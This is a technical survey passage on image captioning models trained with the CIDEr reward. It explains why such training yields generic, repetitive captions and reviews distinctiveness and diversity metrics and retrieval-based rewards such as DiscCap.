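# Distinctiveness and Diversity Objectives in Caption Reward Training

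## Image captioning, the CIDEr reward and the sameness it produces

Image captioning means generating a sentence that describes a photograph. In a captioning model, an encoder, usually a neural network that already recognises objects, turns the picture into lists of numbers. A decoder then produces the sentence one word at a time, based on the picture and the preceding words. Researchers score the caption by comparing it with captions that people wrote for the same picture, and since late 2016 they have commonly trained models directly on such a score, usually CIDEr. CIDEr measures how much the word sequences in the generated caption overlap with those in the human captions.

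Training on CIDEr raises CIDEr and most other standard scores, but it also tends to produce safe captions that would fit many images equally well. Researchers have since proposed changes to the training objective to improve either distinctiveness, which is how well a caption identifies its own image among others, or diversity, which is how much several captions for the same image differ.

### The COCO captions and cross-entropy training

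Most of the experiments use COCO, a Microsoft dataset of everyday photographs from Flickr. To collect the captions, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk describe each image in one sentence of at least eight words. They told the workers to describe all the important parts of the scene and leave out unimportant details. Five people captioned each image, and their sentences are the reference captions used for both training and scoring. Captioning papers generally split the data the same way, with 113,287 images for training, 5,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing.

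Five people describing the same picture agree on some words and not on others. Chen and colleagues found that nearly everyone writes "elephant" if a picture contains one, but people use adjectives like "bright" inconsistently. The details that distinguish a picture from a similar one are often those that people mention inconsistently.

The older way to train a captioner is cross-entropy training. For a reference caption with words $w_1^*, \dots, w_T^*$, the loss is

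$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w_t^* \mid w_1^*, \dots, w_{t-1}^*),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and the probability also depends on the image. Minimising the loss means giving high probability to each next word that the human writer chose. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, point to two weaknesses. During training the model always continues from a person's words, but in use it has to continue from its own, so errors accumulate. And the loss is a different quantity from the scores by which researchers go on to judge the captions.

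### How CIDEr scores a caption

Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) designed CIDEr to measure consensus, or how close a sentence comes to the way most people describe the image. They compute the score in four steps.

The first step is to split the candidate caption and every reference caption into all their sequences of one to four words. For instance, "a living room" contains three single words, two pairs and one triple.

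Next, each sequence gets a weight. For a sequence $k$ in a caption $c$, the weight is

$$g_k(c) = \frac{\text{count of } k \text{ in } c}{\text{count of all sequences in } c} \times \log \frac{\text{number of images}}{\text{number of images with } k \text{ in a reference caption}}.$$

The second factor is larger for rarer words. In a dataset of 100,000 images, a word that appears in the references of 10,000 images gets a factor of about 2.3, and one that appears in the references of only 100 gets about 6.9.

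The weights for sequences of length $n$ form a vector $g^n(c)$. The third step compares the candidate's vector with that of each reference caption $s_j$ by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if the captions share nothing. The last step averages over the $m$ references and then over the four lengths:

$$\mathrm{CIDEr}_n(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert}, \qquad \mathrm{CIDEr}(c) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\mathrm{CIDEr}_n(c).$$

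Nearly everyone uses a variant, CIDEr-D, which Vedantam and colleagues designed to be harder to game. It lowers the score of captions whose length differs from the references, gives no credit for repeating a phrase more often than a reference does, and multiplies the result by 10. Papers then usually multiply the score by another 100, writing 1.26 as 126. A reported CIDEr of 126 corresponds to an average similarity of about 0.126, and 100 is not the maximum score.

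CIDEr gives extra weight to rare words, but using it as a reward can still lead to bland captions, in large part because it averages similarity over the references. In a simplified case with single words only, five reference captions share one ordinary word of weight 1, and each also has its own rarer word of weight 2. A candidate with only the shared word has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ with every reference, so it averages 0.45. Adding the first writer's rare word raises the similarity with that reference to 1 but lowers it to 0.2 with each of the other four, so the average falls to 0.36. The score drops by a fifth even though the added word is correct and has double weight. If two of the five writers had used that rare word, the longer candidate would have averaged 0.52, higher than the shorter one.

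CIDEr penalizes human captions in the same way. Chen and colleagues scored one additional human caption per test image against the five references and got a CIDEr-D of 85.4. *Group-based Distinctive Image Captioning with Memory Difference Encoding and Attention* (2025) reports 83.1 for reference captions scored against one another, and explains that distinctive words do not appear in all the references. Good captioning models score well above 100, so they match the consensus better than people do, but this is a narrower skill than describing a picture.

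Vedantam and colleagues told the people describing their own test images that a good description should help others recognise the image in a collection of similar ones, but the COCO instructions contain no such request.

### The self-critical update

CIDEr is a number computed on a finished sentence, so one cannot differentiate it with respect to the model's parameters as one can the cross-entropy loss. Rennie and colleagues got round this with reinforcement learning, in a method they called self-critical sequence training, or SCST. Training starts with cross-entropy and then switches. For each image the model produces two captions. One is a random sample $w^s$, with each word drawn according to its probability. The other is the greedy caption $\hat{w}$, which takes the most probable word at every step. With $r$ for the CIDEr-D score, the gradient of the loss is approximately

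$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta) \approx -\bigl(r(w^s) - r(\hat{w})\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w^s).$$

Training makes the sampled caption more probable if it scores higher than the greedy caption and less probable if it scores lower. Subtracting the greedy caption's score leaves the expected gradient unchanged but makes the estimate much less noisy.

If the greedy caption scores 1.10 and a sampled caption scores 1.30, the difference is +0.20. For a word in the sample that had a probability of 0.30, the derivative of the loss with respect to the word's raw score in the decoder is 0.20 × (0.30 − 1) = −0.14, so a step of gradient descent raises that raw score. If a second sample scores 0.85, the difference is −0.25 and the derivative for the same word is +0.175, so the step lowers its raw score. The same difference multiplies the derivative for every word in a sample, whether or not the word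 affected the caption's score. So if a sampled caption scores lower than the greedy one because it mentions a real detail that only one of five writers noticed, the update makes the whole sentence less likely, including that detail.

Training with the CIDEr reward raised the CIDEr score of Rennie and colleagues' simplest model on the COCO test images to 106.3, from 90.9 after cross-entropy training. BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR, three other standard scores based on overlap with the references, also rose. Training on METEOR instead lowered CIDEr to 80.5. These results are largely why CIDEr became the usual reward. It could still be gamed, despite the safeguards in CIDEr-D. Until the researchers counted the end-of-sentence marker as a word, most of the gains came from fragments such as "with a" and "and a".

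The recipe is still in use. *Dual-Stream Collaborative Transformer for Image Captioning* (2026) pretrains with cross-entropy on COCO and then fine-tunes on CIDEr-D, but its baseline is the mean reward of several captions instead of the greedy caption's reward. *MGRL-RSCC* (2026), which describes changes between two aerial or satellite images of the same place, keeps the greedy baseline but uses a different reward and adds the cross-entropy loss back in.

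### Different images, one caption

*Compare and Reweight* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) shows two photographs of living rooms. People mentioned wooden floors and a big table next to a book shelf when describing the first, and a Persian rug, brown walls and sunlight when describing the second. A model trained on CIDEr captioned both "A living room with a couch and a table."

Luo, Price and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions*, found that a CIDEr-trained model produced only 2,640 different sentences for the 5,000 validation images. They blame the training objectives, including cross-entropy, for encouraging models to "play it safe". Wang and colleagues similarly argue that both CIDEr and cross-entropy training lead a model towards an "average" caption, close to all the references at once.

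Wang and colleagues measured how much worse the CIDEr stage makes the problem. They trained four captioning models with and without it and compared R@1, the percentage of captions for which a separate retrieval model ranks the right image first. The models differ mainly in their decoders and in how they represent the image. FC compresses the whole image into a single vector, Att2in and Transformer use features of separate regions, and UpDown uses both.

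| Model | CIDEr, cross-entropy | CIDEr, after CIDEr training | R@1, cross-entropy | R@1, after CIDEr training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC | 97.9 | 104.4 | 15.4 | 11.4 |
| Att2in | 110.0 | 118.0 | 17.4 | 16.0 |
| UpDown | 111.3 | 121.9 | 20.1 | 18.5 |
| Transformer | 110.1 | 125.1 | 21.5 | 23.4 |

CIDEr rose for all four models. R@1 fell for three of them and rose for the Transformer, the strongest of the four. Wang and colleagues write that the baselines trained on CIDEr do worse on retrieval, without noting the Transformer as an exception, but its R@5 and R@10 rose too. With 5,000 test captions per model, only FC's drop in R@1 is far outside sampling error. The other three changes in R@1, including the Transformer's rise, are each about two standard errors if one treats the runs as independent samples.

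The exception likely arises because a caption can fail to retrieve its image by being wrong as well as by being generic. The Transformer gained 15 points of CIDEr, more than any other model, and a more accurate caption may be easier to match to its image even if its phrasing is plainer. The phrasing does seem to have become plainer. Wang and colleagues also measured how closely each caption resembles the reference captions of similar images, and for the Transformer this resemblance rose from 81.0 to 86.7. The identical living-room captions also came from the CIDEr-trained Transformer. CIDEr training therefore made captions worse at identifying their images in some of the four models but not all, while it increased the resemblance to similar images' reference captions in all four.

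### One image, one caption

A second complaint is that the model repeats itself when asked for several captions of the same picture. In *Describing like Humans*, Wang and Chan (2019) drew ten random samples from an Att2in model trained on CIDEr, for a photograph of a wet street. All ten read "a group of people walking in the rain with umbrellas". The set scored 0.000 on Self-CIDEr, a diversity score that is 0 for identical captions and close to 1 for captions with almost nothing in common. The five human captions scored 0.970, and two of them described a man putting his head out of a doorway, which the model never mentioned. The repeated caption still scored well on CIDEr, at 147.7.

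The sameness comes from how CIDEr training changes the model's word probabilities. Rennie and colleagues report the average log probability per word for some of their captions. For one picture, the cross-entropy and self-critical versions of a model both produced "a bird flying over a body of water". Converted to probabilities, the average is about 0.60 per word before CIDEr training and 0.98 after it. Over eight words, this means the first version would generate that exact sentence less than once in fifty samples, and the second nearly nine times in ten.

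Cross-entropy training keeps more variety than CIDEr training, but part of that variety is error. For a picture of a woman playing a video game, Wang and Chan's model scored 0.905 on Self-CIDEr after cross-entropy training and 0.273 after CIDEr training, while the average CIDEr of its samples rose from 71.8 to 129.6. In *Analysis of diversity-accuracy tradeoff in image captioning*, Luo and Shakhnarovich (2020) tried to recover the lost variety by changing how words are sampled from a CIDEr-trained model. One method was to raise the temperature, which flattens the probabilities so that unlikely words come up more often. The captions became more varied, but under every method the CIDEr-trained model had a worse tradeoff between variety and accuracy than the model trained with cross-entropy alone. They guess that CIDEr training leaves a sharp peak of probability and a noisy tail, so that sampling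 outside the peak produces bad words.

Low distinctiveness and low diversity are easy to confuse because one kind of training worsens both, but solving one need not solve the other. A model could give every photograph a caption that fits no other photograph and repeat it word for word each time, so its captions would be perfectly distinctive but have no diversity. It could also produce ten different wordings for one living room that all suit the living room next door. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a human caption, "an image of a living room setting with furniture and curtains", which is worded differently from "a living room with furniture and curtains" but does no more to identify the room. The two problems therefore need different training signals. Making captions distinctive requires information about other images, or at least about which details would rule them out. A diversity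 objective has to compare several captions of the same image, which the self-critical reward does not do because it is computed for one sentence at a time.

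## How distinctiveness and diversity are measured

The standard scores evaluate one caption at a time against only its own image's references, so researchers report separate measures of distinctiveness and diversity alongside CIDEr. Several of these measures also serve as training rewards, so a model can learn to exploit their weaknesses.

### Asking people to pick the image

The most direct test of distinctiveness is to give a person the caption and see whether they can find the image. Luo and colleagues ran this test as a forced choice on Mechanical Turk. Each trial shows a caption, the target image it describes, and a distractor image, with the two images in random order. Five workers answer each trial, and the main score is the share of trials in which at least four choose the target.

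The threshold of four limits the effect of guessing. If all five workers guess, at least three of them will be right in half the trials, at least four in about 19%, and all five in about 3%.

The choice of distractor also matters, because almost any caption of a living room is enough to distinguish it from a picture of a giraffe. Luo and colleagues used image pairs built by other researchers, who first matched each of the 5,000 test images with the most visually similar other image by comparing feature vectors from an image-recognition network. They then ran a captioning model on the images and kept the 1,000 pairs whose generated captions shared the most words. The test therefore concentrates on images that captioning models tend to describe alike.

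On these pairs, human captions passed the four-out-of-five test 82.4% of the time, and captions from a CIDEr-trained model passed 56.0% of the time. The people who wrote the human captions had not seen the distractors.

*Group-based Distinctive Image Captioning with Memory Difference Encoding and Attention* varies the design by showing six similar images at once, which lowers the chance of a lucky guess from 50% to 17%. It reports the average share of correct answers. A CIDEr-trained model scored 61.9%, which can't be compared with Luo and colleagues' percentages. Twenty people took part, but the test used only 50 captions per model, so a gap of a few points between models is weak evidence, however many people judge each caption.

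A worker can pick the right image from a badly written caption. For an image of a plane at dusk, one of Luo and colleagues' models wrote a caption beginning "a sunset of a sunset with a sunset". That may well lead a worker to the right image, but it is useless as a description.

### R@K: a retrieval model picks the image

Human tests are slow and expensive, so most papers replace the person with a retrieval model. The model scores how well a generated caption matches every image in a pool, and ranks the images by that score. If $\text{rank}_i$ is the position of caption $i$'s own image and there are $N$ captions, then

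$$R@K = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\text{rank}_i \le K],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose four captions place their own images 1st, 3rd, 7th and 40th. Then R@1 is 25, R@5 is 50 and R@10 is 75. These three values of $K$ are still the routine ones in *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a text on vision-language models.

Wang and colleagues use the retrieval model VSE++, which turns images and captions into vectors in a shared space and compares them by cosine similarity. Random ranking of the 5,000 images in the pool would give an R@1 of 0.02, so even the CIDEr-trained models' scores of 11 to 23 in the previous section are far above chance.

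An R@K score is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the image pool. When Luo and colleagues tested their own retrieval model on human captions, R@1 fell from 47.9 with 1,000 images to 26.1 with 5,000, because the larger pool contains more images that fit each caption.

R@K scores also depend on the retrieval model. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the best R@1 under VSE++ is 26.5. The same table lists 45.3 for another team's captioner, with a warning that this team used its own retrieval model and procedure. *Distinctive Image Captioning via CLIP Guided Group Optimization* (2022) uses CLIP, a retrieval model pretrained on a very large set of web image-text pairs, and calls the resulting score R@K-CLIP.

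*Fine-Grained Image Captioning with Global-Local Discriminative Objective* (2020) uses the captioning model itself for retrieval instead of a separate model. It ranks 5,000 images by the probability the captioning model assigns to a caption given each image. This tests whether the model's captions depend on the image in a way the same model can detect. It is weaker evidence that a person or another model could identify the image from the caption, because the same model generates and scores the captions.

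R@K also counts some good retrievals as failures, because it accepts only one image per caption. *Evaluating Text-to-Image Matching using Binary Image Selection (BISON)* (2019) gives examples in which the retrieved image suits the caption but counts as an error, and concludes that image retrieval measures are "very unreliable". *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance* (2024) had human annotators check the retrievals of its model, which reached an R@1 of 56.3 on COCO. Most of the supposed errors came from noise in the dataset or from images and captions that were too similar. Accepting a single image is only partly a flaw for judging distinctiveness, since a caption that suits two images is not distinctive, but it makes R@K a poor guide to whether a caption is correct.

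A more serious problem is that retrieval models and people differ on which captions are distinctive. Luo and colleagues tested their retrieval model on the same pairs of images as the workers. It picked the target for 74.3% of the human captions and 79.8% of the captions from a model trained partly to improve its retrieval results. By contrast, 82.4% of the human captions passed the four-out-of-five test with the workers, but only 64.6% of the captioning model's did. A second retrieval model, with the same design but not used in the training, picked the target for 79.1% of the machine captions and 74.1% of the human ones. The higher score for machine captions is therefore not specific to one trained network, though it may be specific to the design.

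*Noise-aware Learning from Web-crawled Image-Text Data for Image Captioning* (2022) likewise found that its generated captions did better at retrieval than the reference captions. It suggests that the reference captions are accurate but lack distinctiveness, because nobody asked the writers to tell images apart. Another possible reason, based on Luo and colleagues' results, is that people's captions contain clues that other people can use but a retrieval model misses.

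In a pool of 5,000 varied photographs, a caption can rule out most of the other images just by naming the main object. *No Detail Left Behind* (Gaur, Singh S and Tapaswi, 2024) presents a harder benchmark, TrueMatch, which tests retrieval within groups of very similar images, so the caption has to mention a finer difference.

### CIDErBtw: overlap with the captions of similar images

Wang and colleagues proposed CIDErBtw, short for between-set CIDEr, as a faster measure that needs no retrieval model once the similar images are known. It asks how closely a caption resembles what people wrote about other, similar images. For a caption $c$,

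$$\mathrm{CIDErBtw}(c) = \frac{1}{KN}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{CIDEr}(c, c_n^k),$$

where $c_n^k$ is the $n$th reference caption of the $k$th similar image. With the usual $K=5$ similar images and $N=5$ reference captions for each, the score is an average over 25 captions. Lower is more distinctive.

Wang and colleagues use VSE++ to find the similar images. It ranks all the reference captions in the same part of the dataset by how well they match the target image. They take the 30 closest captions, which must come from at least six images because each image has five captions. Even if the target is one of these images, at least five others remain, and the five that match best form the set.

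For one of the living rooms in the previous section, "A living room with a couch and a table" has a CIDErBtw of 141.5, while four human captions of the room score between 40.2 and 73.0. The same sentence scores 174.2 for the second living room, because that room has a different set of similar images.

Distinctiveness scores depend on which similar images are used for comparison. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *On Distinctive Image Captioning via Comparing and Reweighting*, used different-sized sets of similar images to score two versions of a CIDEr-trained Transformer, the ordinary one and one trained with more weight on the distinctive reference captions.

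| Similar images | Ordinary version | Reweighted version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, chosen by VSE++ | 93.1 | 92.2 | 0.9 |
| 5, chosen by VSE++ | 86.7 | 84.7 | 2.0 |
| 15, chosen by VSE++ | 74.1 | 71.1 | 3.0 |
| 5, chosen by CIDEr | 135.4 | 135.2 | 0.2 |

The models stay in the same order as the number of images changes, but the gap between them more than triples between one image and fifteen, although Wang and colleagues call the difference stable. In the last row, the similar images are those whose reference captions have the highest CIDEr similarity to the target's. Their captions are often almost the same as the target's, so any accurate caption overlaps heavily with them and the gap nearly vanishes.

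The main weakness of CIDErBtw is that a caption can improve its score by being wrong, because the formula contains neither the target image nor its reference captions. If a model describes a living room as a giraffe in a river, the caption shares almost nothing with the captions of other living rooms and gets an excellent (low) score. Adding a piano that is not there also improves the score, but by less. *Group-based Distinctive Image Captioning* therefore warns that CIDErBtw can only compare models with similar CIDEr scores.

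In Wang and colleagues' results, CL-Cap, a model trained with mismatched captions as negative examples, has a better CIDErBtw than their best-known variant (81.3 against 84.0, where lower is better) but a much lower CIDEr (114.2 against 128.5). When people had to choose between the target and a similar image, they were right for 75.8% of CL-Cap's captions and 79.6% of the other model's. Ranking by R@5 gave the same order as this human test for all four models in the comparison, including these two.

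Three later measures bring the target's reference captions back in. *Group-based Distinctive Image Captioning with Memory Difference Encoding and Attention* proposes two of them:

- **CIDErRank** computes the caption's CIDEr against the references of the target and of each of the five similar images, and gives the position of the target in that list. The best value is 1 and the worst is 6. An irrelevant caption has no reason to rank its own image first, so it should average about 3.5.
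- **DisWordRate** first collects the words that occur in the target's references but in none of the similar images' references. For each of the target's references, it finds the share of these distinctive words that the caption also uses, and it keeps the highest share.

The third, DisCIDEr, comes from *Improving Reference-based Distinctive Image Captioning with Contrastive Rewards* (2023). It gives more weight to word sequences in the target's references that are rare among the references of similar images. For example, "fireplace" counts for more if only the target's references mention one. Under all three, a caption gains nothing by inventing a piano unless one of the target's references mentions it.

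These measures can move in opposite directions for the same model. In *Group-based Distinctive Image Captioning*, CIDEr training worsened a Transformer's CIDErBtw from 74.8 to 83.2 and its DisWordRate from 16.8% to 14.7%, but improved its average CIDErRank from 2.47 to 2.38. The captions used fewer distinctive words and moved closer to the references of similar images, but they moved even closer to their own references. This fits the Transformer's rise in R@1 in the previous section.

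Wang and colleagues also checked CIDErBtw and VSE++ retrieval against human judgement of single captions. They compared pairs of captions from two different models, from one model trained in two ways, and from the top two outputs of a single model, using 200 images for each comparison. Six people judged which caption in each pair was more distinctive. Over all 600 pairs, the correlation with their judgement was 0.187 for CIDErBtw and 0.134 for retrieval. Wang and colleagues conclude that CIDErBtw is the more suitable measure, but a gap of 0.05 is too small to settle that with 600 pairs, and both correlations are weak. Both measures are more useful when averaged over thousands of captions than when applied to a single caption.

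### Diversity within one image's captions

Researchers measure diversity by generating several captions for one image, usually five or ten, and comparing them with one another. The simplest measures count distinct word sequences. Div-1 is the number of different words in the set divided by the total number of words, and Div-2 is the number of different pairs of consecutive words divided by the same total.

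A second measure, mBLEU, uses BLEU, which is mainly the share of a caption's word sequences that also occur in its references. For a set $C$ of $m$ captions, mBLEU treats the other captions in the set as the references:

$$\mathrm{mBLEU}_n = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{BLEU}_n(c_i,\; C \setminus c_i),$$

where $n$ is the longest sequence counted. A lower value means more diversity.

Wang and Chan object that mBLEU compares each caption with all the others pooled together, which hides differences between captions. They compare a set containing "zebras grazing grass", "grazing grass" and "zebras grazing" with a set containing "zebras grazing" three times. When mBLEU counts single words and word pairs, both sets score 1, the least diverse score possible, because every word and pair in each caption also appears somewhere in the other two. Comparing the captions two at a time distinguishes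 the sets, because no two captions in the first are identical.

Their own measure, Self-CIDEr, uses these pairwise comparisons. It builds on latent semantic analysis, a method for finding the main topics in a collection of texts. Each caption is written as a vector of word counts, and the $m$ vectors form the columns of a matrix $M$. The singular values of $M$ measure how strongly the set extends in each of several independent directions, which can be thought of as topics. If all the captions are identical, their vectors lie along one direction and only one singular value is above zero. If they share no words and their vectors have equal length, all $m$ singular values are equal.

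The singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $M^{\mathsf T}M$, and the entries of that matrix are the similarities between pairs of captions. So the calculation needs only the similarities, and Wang and Chan replace the word-count similarities with CIDEr on a scale from 0 to 1. The steps are:

1. Compute the CIDEr similarity of every pair of captions and put the results in an $m \times m$ matrix. The diagonal is 1, because each caption is identical to itself.
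2. Find the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_m$ of the matrix.
3. Divide the largest root by the sum of the roots: $r = \sqrt{\lambda_1}\,/\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sqrt{\lambda_i}$.
4. Take $-\log_m r$ as the score.

The ratio $r$ is 1 when one topic accounts for everything and $1/m$ when all topics are equally strong, so the logarithm gives a score from 0 to 1.

With two captions of similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $1+s$ and $1-s$. If $s=1$, they are 2 and 0, so $r=1$ and the score is 0. If $s=0$, both are 1, so $r=0.5$ and the score is 1. If $s=0.6$, their square roots are about 1.265 and 0.632, so $r$ is about 0.667 and the score is about 0.58. The scale is steep near the bottom, so two captions with a similarity of 0.9 already score 0.30.

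Wang and Chan tested Self-CIDEr on 100 images, each with one set of captions written by people and eight generated by models. Three workers rated the diversity of each set from 0 to 1. The correlation with their average rating was 0.616 for Self-CIDEr, slightly higher than the 0.585 for a version of mBLEU that averages over sequence lengths from one to four. Self-CIDEr is therefore a reasonable stand-in for human ratings, but the test does not show that it picks out differences in meaning, because workers were told to count differences in words, phrases and sentence structure as well.

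Any comparison also has to use caption sets of the same size. Luo and Shakhnarovich say that comparing Self-CIDEr across sets of different sizes is not very meaningful.

### Variety that comes from mistakes

Neither mBLEU nor Self-CIDEr uses the image or its reference captions, so five captions about five unrelated scenes would score close to 1 on Self-CIDEr for any photograph. Wang and Chan found that random samples from two older models ranked as more diverse than captions written by people, but they note that random sampling fails to produce fluent sentences. They therefore plot diversity against accuracy, measured by average CIDEr, and look for models that come close to people on both.

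Luo and Shakhnarovich show that the diversity scores are easy to raise by changing only the sampling temperature. They generated five captions per image with a model trained with cross-entropy and scored the most probable of the five with SPICE, a standard measure based on objects, attributes and relations.

| Temperature | SPICE | Div-1 | Div-2 | mBLEU, up to 4 words | Vocabulary | Captions not in the training set |
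|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.3 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 1,683 | 75.6% |
| 0.8 | 16.6 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 3,206 | 94.4% |
| 1.0 | 14.4 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 4,875 | 98.7% |

Every diversity measure improves as the temperature goes up, and accuracy falls by about a fifth, even though the model is the same from the first row to the last.

AllSPICE scores the diversity and accuracy of generated captions together. It builds on SPICE, which turns a caption and its reference captions into two graphs of objects, attributes and relations, then measures how well the graphs match. The SPICE score combines precision, the share of the caption's items that are in the reference graph, with recall, the share of the reference items that the caption covers. AllSPICE merges all the generated captions for an image into one graph before making the comparison.

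Suppose the reference graph has ten items and the generated captions together contain four, all correct. Precision is 1 and recall is 0.4, so AllSPICE, their harmonic mean, is 0.57. Another caption that only repeats those four items doesn't change the score. One that adds two more correct items raises it to 0.75, and one that adds two wrong items lowers it to 0.50. Many papers instead report an oracle score, which counts only the best caption in the set, so adding wrong captions doesn't lower it. As Luo and Shakhnarovich generated more captions per image, oracle CIDEr tended to rise while AllSPICE fell, because the extra captions were more likely to add an error than a new correct detail.

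AllSPICE still depends on what the five people who wrote the reference captions happened to mention. If a generated caption correctly mentions a clock on the wall but no reference does, AllSPICE counts the clock as an error.

### Counting words and captions across images

Some papers measure variety over the whole test set, usually by the size of the vocabulary or the number of different captions. These counts are easy to make and reveal severe repetition. The number of different captions also limits measured distinctiveness, because a retrieval model produces the same ranking for identical captions, so only one of the images that share a caption can come first. The model in the previous section that wrote 2,640 different captions for 5,000 images could not have had an R@1 above 52.8 on that pool, however good the retrieval model.

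Vocabulary size depends heavily on how many captions one counts. The Transformer models that Wang and colleagues compared used between 593 and 695 different words on the 5,000 test images, and one of them used 4,102 on the much larger training set. In Wang and Chan's study, 25,000 human captions contained more different words than the 50,000 captions from any one model. But a large vocabulary can come from errors, as the temperature experiment shows, and a model can still produce many different sentences by combining a small set of words in new ways.

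### Synonyms add diversity without distinctiveness

Suppose a model produces "a living room with a couch and a table" three times for one photograph. The set has 7 different words out of 27, so its Div-1 is 0.26. If the second caption becomes "a lounge with a sofa and a table" and the third becomes "a sitting room with a settee and a table", the set has 11 different words out of 26, and Div-1 rises to 0.42. All three captions still fit the same rooms, so none is more distinctive than the others.

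Self-CIDEr does not solve this problem, because CIDEr compares words rather than meanings. Wang and Chan list the CIDEr similarity between "a group of people are playing football on a grass covered field" and several altered versions. Changing the wording to "a couple of boys are playing soccer" lowers the similarity to 0.261, and the two captions as a set would score 0.82 on Self-CIDEr. Replacing the whole scene with people watching television lowers the similarity to 0.072, for a score of 0.95. Two captions that Wang and Chan treat as having the same meaning would therefore get most of the available score.

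An unusual synonym can improve a distinctiveness score. If the people who described similar living rooms wrote "couch", a model that writes "settee" overlaps less with their captions and gets a lower CIDErBtw. The word wouldn't help anyone choose between the pictures in the forced-choice test, because both show a couch.

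## Adding an image-retrieval reward to CIDEr

The forced-choice test would make a good training reward, but people are too slow to score the more than two million captions sampled during twenty passes through the COCO training images. Luo and colleagues replaced the people with a retrieval model and subtracted its loss from the CIDEr reward. Later papers call this method DiscCap.

### How the reward works

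The retrieval model uses the VSE++ design, and $s(I,c)$ is the cosine similarity it computes between an image $I$ and a caption $c$. Luo and colleagues trained it on COCO images and their human captions, then froze it while training the captioning model. Later methods use CLIP instead.

The captioning model first goes through 40 epochs of cross-entropy training. Another 20 epochs of self-critical training follow, with the new reward in place of plain CIDEr. Each update uses a batch of 128 images:

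1. The captioning model samples a caption for every image in the batch.
2. The retrieval model computes the similarity of every caption to every image. Each caption now has its own image and 127 distractors, and each image has its own caption and 127 captions of other images.
3. Each caption gets a loss made of two parts,

$$L(c,I) = \max_{I'}\bigl[0.2 + s(I',c) - s(I,c)\bigr]_+ + \max_{c'}\bigl[0.2 + s(I,c') - s(I,c)\bigr]_+,$$

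where $I'$ runs over the distractors, $c'$ runs over the other captions, and $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

4. The reward is $R(c,I) = \mathrm{CIDEr}(c) - \lambda L(c,I)$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the retrieval loss.
5. The greedy caption gets a reward in the same way, and the difference between the two rewards drives the usual self-critical update.

Both parts of the loss are hinge losses. The first is zero only if the caption matches its own image at least 0.2 better than it matches any distractor. The second is zero only if the caption matches the image at least 0.2 better than any other caption in the batch does. Only the hardest distractor and the hardest rival caption affect the loss. Once a caption meets both margins, the loss is zero and only CIDEr can still raise the reward.

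The captioning model receives only the image it is describing, both in training and in use. The distractors affect only the reward, from which the model can learn which kinds of detail usually set one photograph apart from others.

A CIDEr-trained model captioned two different photographs "a large airplane is flying in the sky". Suppose this is the greedy caption for one of them, with a CIDEr of 1.25, and the sampled caption is "a large airplane taking off from runway", with a CIDEr of 1.20. The sampled caption has a similarity of 0.50 with its own image and 0.40 with the closest distractor, and the best rival caption has a similarity of 0.45 with the image. The sampled caption's loss is (0.2 + 0.40 − 0.50) + (0.2 + 0.45 − 0.50) = 0.25. The greedy caption has a similarity of 0.45 with the image and 0.43 with the closest distractor, so its loss against the same rival is 0.18 + 0.20 = 0.38.

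| | CIDEr | Loss | Reward, λ = 0 | Reward, λ = 1 | Reward, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled caption | 1.20 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 0.95 | −1.30 |
| Greedy caption | 1.25 | 0.38 | 1.25 | 0.87 | −2.55 |
| Difference | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.05 | +0.08 | +1.25 |

With CIDEr alone, the update makes the more specific sentence less likely, but any λ above about 0.4 makes it more likely. At λ = 1, lowering the loss by 0.1 raises the reward as much as 10 points of CIDEr on the usual scale. At λ = 10, the same reduction counts as much as 100 points, nearly the whole score of an ordinary caption.

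The retrieval loss can't serve as the only reward, because it doesn't directly penalise bad English. Luo and colleagues also tried combining it with cross-entropy training, but the model seemed stuck when λ was small, and the captions abruptly became less fluent when λ was larger. Combining the retrieval loss with CIDEr was easier to control.

### What changed in the captions

Luo and colleagues tested the Att2in model on the 1,000 hard image pairs from the forced-choice test. The last two columns below show the percentage of pairs in which the retrieval model chose the target image and the percentage in which at least four of five people did.

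| Captions | CIDEr | SPICE | Retrieval model | People, four of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy training | 122.0 | 21.3 | 68.6 | 59.1 |
| CIDEr reward only | 126.0 | 22.6 | 68.2 | 56.0 |
| λ = 1 | 127.7 | 23.0 | 72.6 | 61.7 |
| λ = 10 | 114.3 | 22.0 | 79.8 | 64.6 |
| Human | – | – | 74.3 | 82.4 |

With λ = 1, captions became easier for people to match to their images, and no standard score fell. With λ = 10, people matched them better still, but CIDEr dropped by almost 12 points. Even then, the reward closed only about a third of the gap between the CIDEr-trained model and human captions.

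The gain from λ = 0 to λ = 1 is about 2.6 standard errors, assuming the two tests are independent. The further gain from λ = 1 to λ = 10 is only about 1.4 standard errors, so on this test alone it could be chance. But a smaller test on 300 validation pairs also shows a gain, from 53.2% at λ = 1 to 65.1% at λ = 10.

Luo and colleagues ran the same test on captions from an earlier method that receives the distractor image as input and suppresses what the two images have in common. Those captions passed 56.9% of the time and had a CIDEr of 76.6. Seeing the distractor should be a large advantage, so Luo and colleagues' model did surprisingly well by learning to mention useful details in general.

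Breaking SPICE down by kind of detail helps show where the improvement came from. These are the scores on the 5,000 validation images and the number of different captions the model produced for them.

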